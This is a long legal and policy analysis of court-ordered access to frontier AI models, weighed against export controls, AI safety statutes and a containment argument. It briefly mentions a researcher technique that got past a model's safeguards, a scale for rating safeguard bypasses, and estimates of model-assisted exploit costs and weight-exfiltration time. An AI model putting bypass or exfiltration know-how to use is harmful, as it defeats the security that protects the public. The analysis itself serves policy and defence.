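Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30, and access returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own account is more detailed. It undertook to:

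- give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- investigate serious misuse and ways around its safeguards quickly, and notify officials;
- provide staff and computing capacity for joint security research;
- work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

It also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but wrongly flags more harmless coding requests.

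The government kept some influence after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said on June 30 that it was still coordinating with officials to expand Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners, American and foreign. Another developer had launched its new models on June 26 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Such a request is not binding, so it should not excuse the developer from an access order. If officials believe that serving a particular rival is dangerous, they can issue a formal order, or the provider can refuse access on security grounds and prove its case.

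### What American export rules cover

The United States briefly had a specific control on model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models and gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Lawyers have since disagreed about whether the announcement repealed the rule. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that BIS formally repealed it only in November 2026. Either way, companies never had to get licences under it.

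Ordinary export rules still apply to technology that no specific control covers. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, giving closed weights to a foreigner is probably a release of technology, which counts as an export even if it happens in California. Exporters need no licence to send such technology to most countries, but they do need one for embargoed destinations, blacklisted companies and certain military uses. The rules generally don't cover weights that anyone may download, because the developer has published them.

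Whether export controls cover API access is more doubtful. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Lutnick assumed the opposite in his letter. He relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about foreign military intelligence, although that rule applies to a short list of countries and his letter applied worldwide.

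Harvard Law Review finds the government's position weak, because a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. The government could reply that a user might distil the model from its answers. But export rules on transfers to foreigners inside the United States exclude programs in the form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make API access controlled. The comparison is good but imperfect, because a distiller can acquire a model's abilities without reconstructing anything. Legion's lawsuit raised the question, but Commerce lifted the order a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on the question by then.

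Congress may settle the matter with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to anything its export rules cover. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the bill had still passed only the House in mid-November. Mayer Brown points out that Congress would hardly need the bill if BIS already had this power.

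A BIS rule that took effect on November 19 also concerns remote access, in this case to chips. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for such chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for American-owned users, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A European company that received model weights and planned to run them in a Singapore data centre might therefore have to wait for a licence while an American competitor did not.

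| What a foreign recipient gets | US export position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Answers through an API | No general licence requirement, but Commerce has claimed the power to impose one by letter |
| A copy of closed weights | No specific control in force; ordinary rules on technology probably apply |
| Published weights | Generally outside the rules |
| Computing time on advanced chips | Depends on where the data centre is and who owns its customers |

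The drafter cannot rely on this table for long. Commerce can privately inform a single company that it needs a licence, so others may not know the rule has changed. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control that describes the models of concern by their technical characteristics. Before issuing an order, a court could then check whether complying with it would require a licence.

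### Security duties in AI safety laws

AI safety laws in Europe, California and New York also affect access, but they regulate how developers protect their models and do not forbid them from serving particular customers.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and the equipment it runs on. Most leading developers have signed the safety and security chapter of the accompanying voluntary code of practice. Signatories must state which attackers, including insiders, their security is meant to stop, and protect the model's weights accordingly, for example by encrypting them and limiting who can read them.

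The code aims to prevent unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft. A rival that connects through an API under a court order is an authorised user, so the provider can serve it without breaching Article 55. A transfer of weights under an order would also be authorised, but the provider would still have to reduce the risk that somebody steals the recipient's copy. The recipient might have no duty under Article 55 if it only ran the model for its own staff, because the Act places that duty on the model's provider. The access order should therefore impose the same security standard on the recipient.

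The code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. A provider could not easily cite Article 55 to withhold the exempt model's weights.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. A developer that breaks its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

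Suppose the framework states that weights never leave the developer's own servers. An order to give them to a rival would force the developer to break that promise or change it. SB 53 allows changes, as long as the developer publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law therefore makes the transfer slower and more public but does not prohibit it, so a strict framework alone would not defeat the order.

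SB 53 also affects models that a developer has kept in-house. Under the law, giving a single outside company access to a model can count as deploying it, and the developer must publish a report on a new model's intended uses and risks before or when it deploys the model. A court that ordered access to an in-house model would have to leave time for the developer to prepare this report.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will apply from January 1, 2027. Later amendments brought it close to California's law, but developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most in California. An order should require a recipient to report a breach to the provider within hours, since the provider might otherwise miss the New York deadline.

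### Three federal proposals

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI before it, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's survey, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in force.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would affect access orders most, because it would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Supplying an unreleased model to a rival under a court order would presumably count as a release, so the order could take effect only after approval. This obstacle would be more predictable than a letter on a Friday evening, because the judge could anticipate the approval requirement and write it into the order.

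Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so a developer could not cite it as a general reason for refusing a careless recipient. The developer would, however, have to stop supplying a model that the regulator had blocked. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for some of their models' actions and place government evaluators inside AI companies. If a court doubted a developer's claim that its model was too dangerous to share, these evaluators could help because they would have tested the model themselves. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

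### A European order and an American licence

Suppose an American developer is dominant in Europe and sells its newest model through an API, but refuses to supply a French company that makes a competing coding assistant. The European Commission finds that the refusal is an abuse of dominance and orders the developer to start supplying the company within 30 days. Ten days later, the US Commerce Department sends the developer a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. The French company and nearly all its staff are foreign persons, so the developer now needs a US licence to comply with the Commission's order.

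The Commission can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. If the developer's annual turnover is $20 billion, the maximum is:

$20,000 million ÷ 365 × 5% ≈ $2.74 million a day

A 19-day delay, as long as the Fable 5 shutdown, could cost the company about $52 million. Supplying the model without a licence could be worse, because a wilful breach of US export law carries up to 20 years in prison.

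#### What the developer can do

The developer could apply for a licence, but Commerce has up to 90 days under its rules to decide an application or refer it to the president, so an answer might come long after the Commission's deadline. The developer may also struggle to provide the information that Commerce wants. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) warns that EU data protection law may prohibit companies from collecting ownership data that another American export rule requires. If Commerce would accept it, an independent assessor in Europe could check the French company's owners and staff and report only the result.

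American controls would still apply if the model ran in Frankfurt, because Lutnick's letter also covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country.

The developer could offer an older model in the meantime. The June order affected only Anthropic's two newest models, and a French coding company would lose much less if it could keep using Opus 4.8. But offering the older model would not fully comply with the Commission's order if competitors were building on a better model.

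The developer could also challenge either government in court. In the United States, the export-control statute rules out most ordinary court review of agency decisions, so the developer would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The first argument would be credible, given BIS's advisory opinions. In Europe, the developer could ask the president of the EU's General Court to suspend the Commission's order, but it would have to show urgency and serious harm that money could not make good.

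As a last resort, the provider could withdraw the model from Europe. It would then be treating the French company like everyone else in Europe, but it would still be disobeying an order to supply, and thousands of European customers would lose the model.

#### Which law yields

Neither law formally gives way to the other. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Ladbroke Racing* (1997) that a company does not break competition law if national legislation leaves it no room to act differently. That case concerned a member state's law. The Commission might accept the same defence based on American law, but the developer could not count on it.

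The EU also has a blocking statute, which forbids European companies, including European subsidiaries of American ones, from complying with listed American sanctions. The list mainly concerns Cuba and Iran and does not include the general export rules. If the Commission added them, the developer's Irish subsidiary would face conflicting legal obligations. The Court of Justice considered such a conflict in *Bank Melli Iran* (2021), after a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom cut off an Iranian bank's telephone and internet service. Deutsche Telekom did about half its business in the United States. The Court held that a national court could annul the cutoff, but had to consider whether annulment would cause the telephone company disproportionate losses.

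In practice the American prohibition would prevail, because the developer's executives and most of its servers are in the United States. The Commission could fine the developer, but a fine would not give the French company access. The Commission would do better to suspend the duty, subject to strict conditions.

The conflict is simpler inside the United States, but it still exists. A federal judge cannot waive a licence requirement, and under the June order even an American recipient such as Legion would have needed a licence for its Canadian staff. A valid federal export control would override state competition law. A federal access statute could state which law prevails, and Ramzanali and Rajan's draft already excuses a provider if giving access would impair its compliance with another law.

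### A clause suspending the duty

A blanket exception for "anything required by law" would be too broad, because the provider would decide alone what the law required and might never resume supply. The clause could read:

"The provider's duty to supply is suspended while, and only as far as, a binding law or official order prohibits it. The provider must:

1. give the monitor a copy of the prohibition within 24 hours;
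2. apply within five working days for any licence that would permit supply, and pursue the application diligently;
3. meanwhile supply the most capable version or model that it may lawfully supply;
4. resume supply within 48 hours of the prohibition ending.

The access period is extended by the length of the suspension."

If the government forbids the provider to show the prohibition to anyone, the monitor will need to confirm it with the agency that issued it. The order should name a monitor who can obtain a security clearance.

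Under this clause, the June events would have caused a recipient limited trouble. A company using Fable 5 would have switched to Opus 4.8 on June 12, regained Fable 5 by July 2, and received about three extra weeks at the end. A Mythos 5 recipient on the government's approved list could have regained access in two weeks.

### Access itself or careless access

Most of these laws conflict only with access that lacks adequate security:

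| Law | API access with the usual safeguards | A copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No conflict | Conflict if the recipient cannot protect the copy |
| California's SB 53 | No conflict | Conflict until the developer revises any framework that rules out the transfer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No conflict | Probably the same as in California |
| An export order like the one in June | Conflict with any recipient that is foreign or has foreign staff | The same |

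A provider that cites Article 55 or SB 53 to refuse ordinary API access is probably wrong, especially if it already serves thousands of other customers under the same law. It would have a better argument if the order required it to remove safeguards, because it must reduce the model's risks as well as protect the weights.

An export order is different because the recipient's nationality triggers it, so no security measure the recipient takes removes the need for a licence. In June, a French company with excellent security needed the same licence as one with poor security. Better security may still persuade officials to grant the licence, and Anthropic got its models back after strengthening its safeguards.

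### When the provider wants the prohibition

The suspension clause gives a provider a reason to encourage new restrictions. Suppose a court has ordered a developer to serve a rival from March. In February, the developer's executives tell officials that the rival has foreign engineers and that the model is dangerous. The Commerce Department then sends a letter restricting access, and the developer tells the court that it cannot comply.

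The June directive is not an example of this, since Anthropic opposed it and lost sales because of it. But it showed that one company's security report can lead to another's product being shut down within days, without a public explanation or a review by other agencies. Although Amazon develops its own models, it had little to gain from the shutdown because it has invested in Anthropic and sells access to Claude.

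American antitrust law will seldom punish a provider for lobbying. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railways had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning for laws that would hurt trucking companies. But a court can still consider the provider's conduct when it decides whether to excuse the provider for disobeying the order. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company could not produce bank records in an American lawsuit because Swiss law prohibited it. The Supreme Court held that this failure alone did not justify dismissing the company's case, but indicated that it might have decided differently if the company had deliberately sought out the legal obstacle.

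A judge cannot order the provider to break an export law, even one the provider asked for, but the order can reduce the provider's incentive to ask for one. The order should require the provider to disclose to the monitor anything it has told officials about restricting the recipient or the model, and to include the recipient in any licence application it makes for its own customers. The second requirement would have mattered in June, when access to Mythos 5 depended on a list of approved organisations, because a provider that helps draw up such a list can exclude a competitor by not mentioning it.

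Industry standards create the same problem more slowly. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score each bypass technique on how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The scale could have helped in June, because a technique that only reveals what weaker models can also do would score low on the first measure. But the companies drafting it are the most likely targets of access orders. If they later write rules on which recipients are secure enough, a regulator should consult smaller companies and test the rules before a court relies on them.

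## Testing whether the order would defeat containment

An order can satisfy every export control and safety law and still spread a capability that nobody can take back. Opponents of compelled access can argue as follows:

1. Some AI capabilities are dangerous in many hands.
2. Containing them depends on having few holders and on the developer's freedom to refuse everyone else.
3. Compelled access adds holders and limits that freedom.
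4. Nobody can recall what leaks.
5. Therefore compelled access defeats containment.

The argument is persuasive if the order would require handing over the weights of a model with a dangerous capability that no downloadable model has. For most other assets, at least one of its premises is false or much weaker than it looks.

### Which capabilities are dangerous in many hands

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a prominent case for the first premise in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They liken AI that could help someone build a biological weapon or disable a power grid to fissile material and chemical weapons. Even governments that distrust one another try to keep these from terrorists, because a small group could do enormous damage with them. The paper proposes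 the same policy for AI, carried out by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into models.

The comparison is imperfect because a model that helps a thief find software flaws can also help the company that fixes them, so adding holders also adds defenders. This objection is strong for web browsers, whose makers can send a fix to most users within days. It is weaker for hospital equipment that technicians rarely update, and weaker still for biology, where a vaccine may take months to develop and distribute.

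The premise is therefore true only of particular capabilities, and the court should make the provider name one. Giving ten more legal software companies access to the best contract-drafting model, for example, does no special harm.

### How long containment lasts

The second premise assumes that a developer can contain a capability by refusing to share it. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that this works only for a while. The first developer to reach a capability spends heavily, but better methods and cheaper computing soon let others reach it for much less. Keeping the capability rare would then require ever more intrusive controls. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer" and says defenders should use it to prepare. If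 a model could help someone make a pathogen, for example, governments could use that time to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers' orders.

On Toner's view, an order does harm if it shortens the buffer. We can roughly estimate how long the buffer would last without the order from how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
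| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The first two figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and finds the first public closed model that matched it. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so by December 3 it was 93 days.

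Cybersecurity matters more for containment, and there the lag is longer. The top open-weight model in October, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, in two ways. On 70 short hacking tasks, it performed about as well as a closed model released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model that was almost seven months older. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

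These figures may understate how long containment lasts. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Open-weight models also do better on benchmarks whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on the private ones.

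General ability can also spread faster than a specific dangerous ability. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing its weights. That may lengthen the buffer for hacking, although someone with the weights could try to train the ability back in.

Almost any competition case takes longer than the buffer of four to seven months. By the time a court rules on a particular model, attackers will probably be able to download a similar one. The containment argument is therefore weak against an order limited to that model. It is much stronger against what rivals most want, which is an order that also covers the developer's future models, or a standing duty that applies on the day a model is released.

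AISI cautions that its results do not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April 2026. If the lag stayed at seven months, these models would have matched it in November. A court should ask for a test of the particular capability rather than rely on an average lag.

### What the order adds to the danger

Even during the buffer, the relevant question is how much danger the order adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, introduced a framework for answering it. They define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technology, such as web search. Their framework requires an analyst to:

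1. identify the threat;
2. estimate the existing risk;
3. examine the existing defences;
4. look for evidence that the model adds to the risk;
5. consider how easily defenders could respond;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

A court can use the same steps if it compares what would happen with the order to what would happen without it. Suppose a rival wants a restricted model that finds software flaws, and the provider fears a criminal gang will get the model and use it to attack hospitals. The gang can already download GLM-5.3. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The order adds only the attacks that are possible with the restricted model but not with GLM-5.3, and only if the gang gets the restricted model through the rival.

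Finding a flaw that nobody has noticed is usually harder than working backwards from a published fix, so the gap between the two models could still be large. The provider could measure the difference by having an independent institute run both models on the same software.

Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI reports that, at advertised prices, one long run of a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests of the two open-weight models.

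The recipient could cite these figures to argue that refusing it access would not keep criminals from using AI. But the figures do not show what would happen if criminals obtained an ability that open models lack.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish the marginal risk of open models for most kinds of misuse. That finding predates models that find thousands of flaws. The marginal-risk framework is still useful, but it can mislead a court that applies it to one order at a time. If each order gives rivals a model only slightly more dangerous than what they already have, every order may seem harmless while the total danger grows. The monitor should therefore also compare each new order with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do two years earlier.

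### Whether the order adds holders

Under the third premise, anyone who can use a model is a "holder", but only a company that has the weights is beyond the provider's control. Even when Project Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic decided who could use Mythos and for what.

An order can also preserve the provider's right to refuse. If it allows immediate suspension with a review afterwards, the provider loses only the freedom to refuse without a good reason. A rival that can buy access also may not need to build a dangerous model of its own, so fewer companies would hold weights that somebody could steal. That argument would not help SpaceX much in the Cursor hypothetical, because SpaceX already trains Grok.

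None of these answers works for weights, because each recipient gets a copy that thieves can steal.

#### The chance of a theft

Suppose that a developer and three cloud companies hold a model's weights, and an order gives copies to ten rivals. If each holder has the same yearly chance *p* of losing its copy, and thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft among *n* holders in *t* years is:

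1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

Take a yearly chance of 2%, which is only an illustration, and assume that open-weight models will catch up in six months:

4 holders: 1 − 0.98^(4 × 0.5) = 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

14 holders: 1 − 0.98^(14 × 0.5) = 1 − 0.98⁷ ≈ 13%

If open-weight models catch up in three months, the figures are about 2% and 7%. The result depends heavily on the yearly chance:

| Yearly chance per holder | 4 holders, 3 months | 14 holders, 3 months | 4 holders, 6 months | 14 holders, 6 months |
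|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 13.2% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 16.4% | 9.8% | 30.2% |

The order more than triples the risk in every row, so the provider can make its point without proving the exact yearly chance. The recipients can reply that three times a very small risk may still be acceptable.

A shorter window gives thieves less time to steal the weights and less time to exploit them before open-weight models catch up. On average, a theft happens halfway through the window, so the thieves' advantage lasts about three months in a six-month window and about six weeks in a three-month one. Because theft is also about half as likely in the shorter window, halving the window cuts the expected time that thieves hold an exclusive capability to about a quarter.

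Holders also differ in security. If the original four each have a yearly risk of 0.5% and the ten rivals each have 5%, the six-month risk rises from 1% to 23%, nearly all of it from the rivals. An order that ranked applicants by security, for instance on RAND's scale, and admitted only the top two would avoid most of this increase.

#### Why thefts may not be independent

The formula can overstate the effect of adding holders because it treats each holder's risk of theft as independent of the others'. In practice, holders may run the same software or rent machines from the same cloud company. In the extreme case, a single shared flaw is the only way in, so thieves can rob either every holder or none. The risk of theft over six months would then be about 1%, whether there were fourteen holders or one.

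It can also understate the effect, because the order may make every holder easier to steal from. Ten more companies would learn how the provider stores and runs the model, and hundreds of their employees could leak or sell that knowledge. If this raised each holder's yearly chance of theft from 2% to 3%, the six-month risk with 14 holders would rise from 13% to 19%. A foreign intelligence service also looks for the weakest holder rather than choosing targets at random, so one careless recipient could add more risk than nine careful ones combined.

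The calculation also counts every theft equally, though some thefts spread the capability more widely than others. A government that steals weights harms national security but may keep them secret, while a gang may publish them or sell them to anybody.

### What stays dangerous after a leak

Nobody can take back copied weights or a saved answer, so the fourth premise is true. But some leaks become less useful over time. An explanation of a router flaw is less useful as owners install the fix, and so is a stolen model once thieves can download an equally capable one.

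The original leak can still do harm, even though what leaked loses value over time. A gang may attack hundreds of hospitals in the first month, and the hospitals cannot get their patients' records back. A leaked method for making a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades, because a software update cannot protect people from it. A court should therefore give irreversibility more weight in biology than in cybersecurity, even if open-weight models lag equally in both.

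Applied to the six assets that an order could open, the argument comes out as follows:

| Asset | Weakest premise | Does the argument succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| User-interaction data | Few conversations contain a dangerous capability | No, though privacy objections remain |
| Training data | Most of it is not dangerous | Only for specialist material, such as data on modifying viruses |
| API access with safeguards | The recipient holds no copy, and the provider can block requests | No, if the model is already on general sale |
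| API access with fewer safeguards | Vetting and monitoring can limit misuse | Partly, because one dangerous answer may be enough |
| Fine-tuning on the provider's servers | The provider can test the altered model | Partly, because tests may miss what the training changed |
| A copy of the weights | None, until downloadable models catch up | Yes |

### Whether more rivals would mean less safety

Compelled access could cause harm even without a leak if it brought more rivals close to the frontier and led each to cut safety work to stay ahead. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* calls this a race to the bottom and cites an early model of it, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

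In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is also the probability that its AI will be safe. Safety work slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest skill minus safety. If all the teams know one another's skill, the leading team chooses:

safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

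The lead is the difference in skill between the first and second teams. Enmity is 0 if a team would value a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and 1 if it would consider that victory no better than a disaster.

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.4, the leader can set its safety level as high as 0.4. If it chose a higher level, the second team could win by doing less safety work. An order that halved the lead would halve the leader's safety level to 0.2. Extra teams can have a similar effect, because with more teams the second is likely to be closer to the first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams were most dangerous when taking risks mattered more than skill.

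The model leaves out much of what makes real companies careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that customers, liability law and regulation can all reward safety. A bank may refuse to buy an unreliable AI system, so safety work can help a developer win. The model also assumes one decisive winner, but the leading AI developers have repeatedly overtaken one another. A developer that expects to lose its lead in three months may have less reason to take a desperate risk.

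Compelled access could make the race safer by reducing enmity, because a rival that knows it can use the winner's model has less to lose by coming second. If an order cut the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 and enmity from 1 to 0.5, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.4. Nobody has measured enmity between AI developers, so this calculation cannot show which effect would be larger. It does show that an order giving a rival the means to overtake the leader, such as weights, is more likely to speed up the race than one that lets the maker of a code editor buy answers.

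Developers could slow the race by agreeing with each other to hold back a dangerous capability, but competition authorities may regard such an agreement as a cartel. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse.

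If regulators did approve a joint pause, an access order should be suspended for the models the pause covers. Otherwise a rival outside the agreement could use the order to obtain what the others had agreed to withhold.

### Whether concentration is itself a danger

The containment argument covers the danger of spreading a capability but not the danger of leaving it with a few companies. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, has raised the second danger. In June 2026 she said that economic, technological and informational power was gathering in the same few hands and that AI was accelerating the trend (MLex, 2026). On September 14 she called for "mechanisms" to deal with such concentrated economic power, according to *Teresa Ribera considera “absolutamente preocupantes” los avisos de los gigantes* (Vélez, 2026).

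Three days later, in a speech in New York, Ribera said a main aim of her enforcement had been to stop large technology companies from using their past dominance to gain power in AI. She also said traditional antitrust enforcement can come too late in digital markets, according to an extract in the European Commission's *Newsroom*. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that she saw competition as a way to reduce AI's risks.

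Ribera has a good point about containment, because if only one developer has a model that can break into most computers, everybody else depends on that developer's honesty and security. Outsiders may also be unable to check its claim that the model is too dangerous to share. A second developer with a similar model could test that claim, and would give customers an alternative if the first abused its position.

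But compelled access does not necessarily supply that second developer. If ten companies build products on one provider's API, the provider still controls the model, and a single fault in it can affect all ten. Kapoor and colleagues call such dependence algorithmic monoculture and argue that open models reduce it because people can adapt them in different ways. Rivals would gain that independence only through access to the weights, which is the kind of access for which the containment argument is strongest.

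Government testing and published admission criteria would address part of Ribera's concern without creating more copies of the model. Testers could check whether it is as dangerous as the developer claims, and an excluded company could challenge a biased decision. The developer and the government would still have a lot of power. A court might reasonably accept a somewhat greater risk of leaks to reduce that power, but it should openly acknowledge the added risk.

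### Four designs

A drafter can keep much of the competitive benefit of access without giving rivals the model's weights. The four designs below differ in what they open and how much they help.

| Design | New copies of the weights | What a rival gains | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded API access | None | The model's answers, for use in its own products | Misuse and distillation |
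| Delayed access | None with an API, one per recipient with weights | An older model | Defenders may waste the delay |
| Access inside secure premises | None | The ability to study or adapt the model | Insiders |
| Separation of applications from models | None | A supplier that does not sell competing products | No new danger from access |

#### Safeguarded API access

This design almost completely answers the containment argument for a model already on general sale. The provider serves thousands of customers, so one more vetted customer adds little to the risk of misuse. Distillation is a greater concern because the recipient competes with the provider, so the order needs the limits and audits that address it.

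A court should be more cautious about ordering access to a restricted model. Adding one security company to a programme of 200 organisations adds less risk than opening the programme to everyone who wants to join, but the court should also consider the precedent. If it admits one company on grounds that hundreds of others share, such as having 50 employees, it will have to admit them too. Published criteria based on whose software the applicant protects would limit how many companies qualify.

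#### Delayed access

An order could require the provider to share a model only after a set time. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as "preparation time" for defenders, and the delay would give them at least that much time. Judging by current figures, the delay for hacking ability would be about seven months.

A fixed delay would soon be wrong, because the lag keeps changing. The order could instead let access begin when an independent institute finds that a downloadable model matches the provider's in the dangerous capability, with a maximum wait of perhaps a year. The institute would have to test that capability separately. Kimi K3.1 Pro's general score, for example, would be a poor guide to its hacking ability, which Moonshot had reduced. Before the maximum wait ends, the provider should also have a chance to show that the danger remains serious.

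Delay suits a recipient that needs the model's ordinary abilities. A legal software company might still want a closed model after an open one has matched its hacking ability, if the closed model drafts better contracts. Delay is of little use to a company whose code editor must offer the newest model to keep its customers. Delaying an order to hand over weights makes the order safer mainly by making it less valuable, because the recipient could by then download a similar model.

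Delay also protects people only if defenders use the time. Hospitals that spend the seven months waiting for money to replace old equipment will be as exposed at the end as they were at the start. The order could let the provider share the model immediately with the companies that make such equipment, while rivals wait.

#### Access inside secure premises

Some recipients need to study or alter a model in ways that an API does not allow. They could do so in a secure building where the weights stay on the provider's machines. American courts use a similar arrangement in patent cases, where the other side's experts may read confidential source code in a locked room on a computer without an internet connection.

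The number of copies does not change, so the theft calculation stays at four holders. The main danger comes from the people who enter the building, but they would struggle to carry the weights out or send them out unnoticed. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier. At one byte per parameter, a copy takes up 2.8 terabytes. If the building's only outgoing connection carried one megabyte a second, sending the copy would take:

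2,800,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2.8 million seconds ≈ 32 days

A connection limited to one megabyte a second can still carry about 250,000 words or word fragments every second, so the recipient could serve a fair number of customers through it. A thief who compressed the weights or stole only part of them might need less than 32 days, so the monitor should investigate any unexplained traffic long before then.

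The recipient also has reason to worry that the provider, a competitor, could watch how it works. An independent cloud company should therefore run the building and keep separate rooms and records for each recipient. That is expensive, and a ten-person start-up might be unable to spare an engineer to work there for months. The design suits a well-funded company, such as one that checks medical devices, that needs to adapt a restricted model better than it suits the maker of a code editor.

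#### Separating applications from models

The last design would separate the part of a developer that builds models from the part that sells products such as code editors, so that the model business has no product of its own to favour. It would not open any models, data or APIs. Telephone regulators have used both full and partial separation. In 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which controlled the lines that competing long-distance companies needed. In 2006 BT, the British incumbent, created Openreach, a division with separate management that had to offer its lines to BT's retail business and competitors on equal terms.

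For AI, a partial separation could give the model business its own managers, accounts and bonuses, and make the developer's code editor buy access through the public API. The model business would then benefit when a competing editor did well, because that editor would be its customer. The model business could still refuse a careless customer, and a refusal on security grounds would be more credible because it would no longer protect the developer's own editor. No new company would receive weights, so the third premise of the containment argument would be false.

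Separation also has drawbacks. Developers improve their models by watching how people use their products, and strict separation would slow that down. Profits from products also help pay for training, which is why Zapata Sevilla would leave developers free to expand. A court would probably hesitate to order separation too, since Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome.

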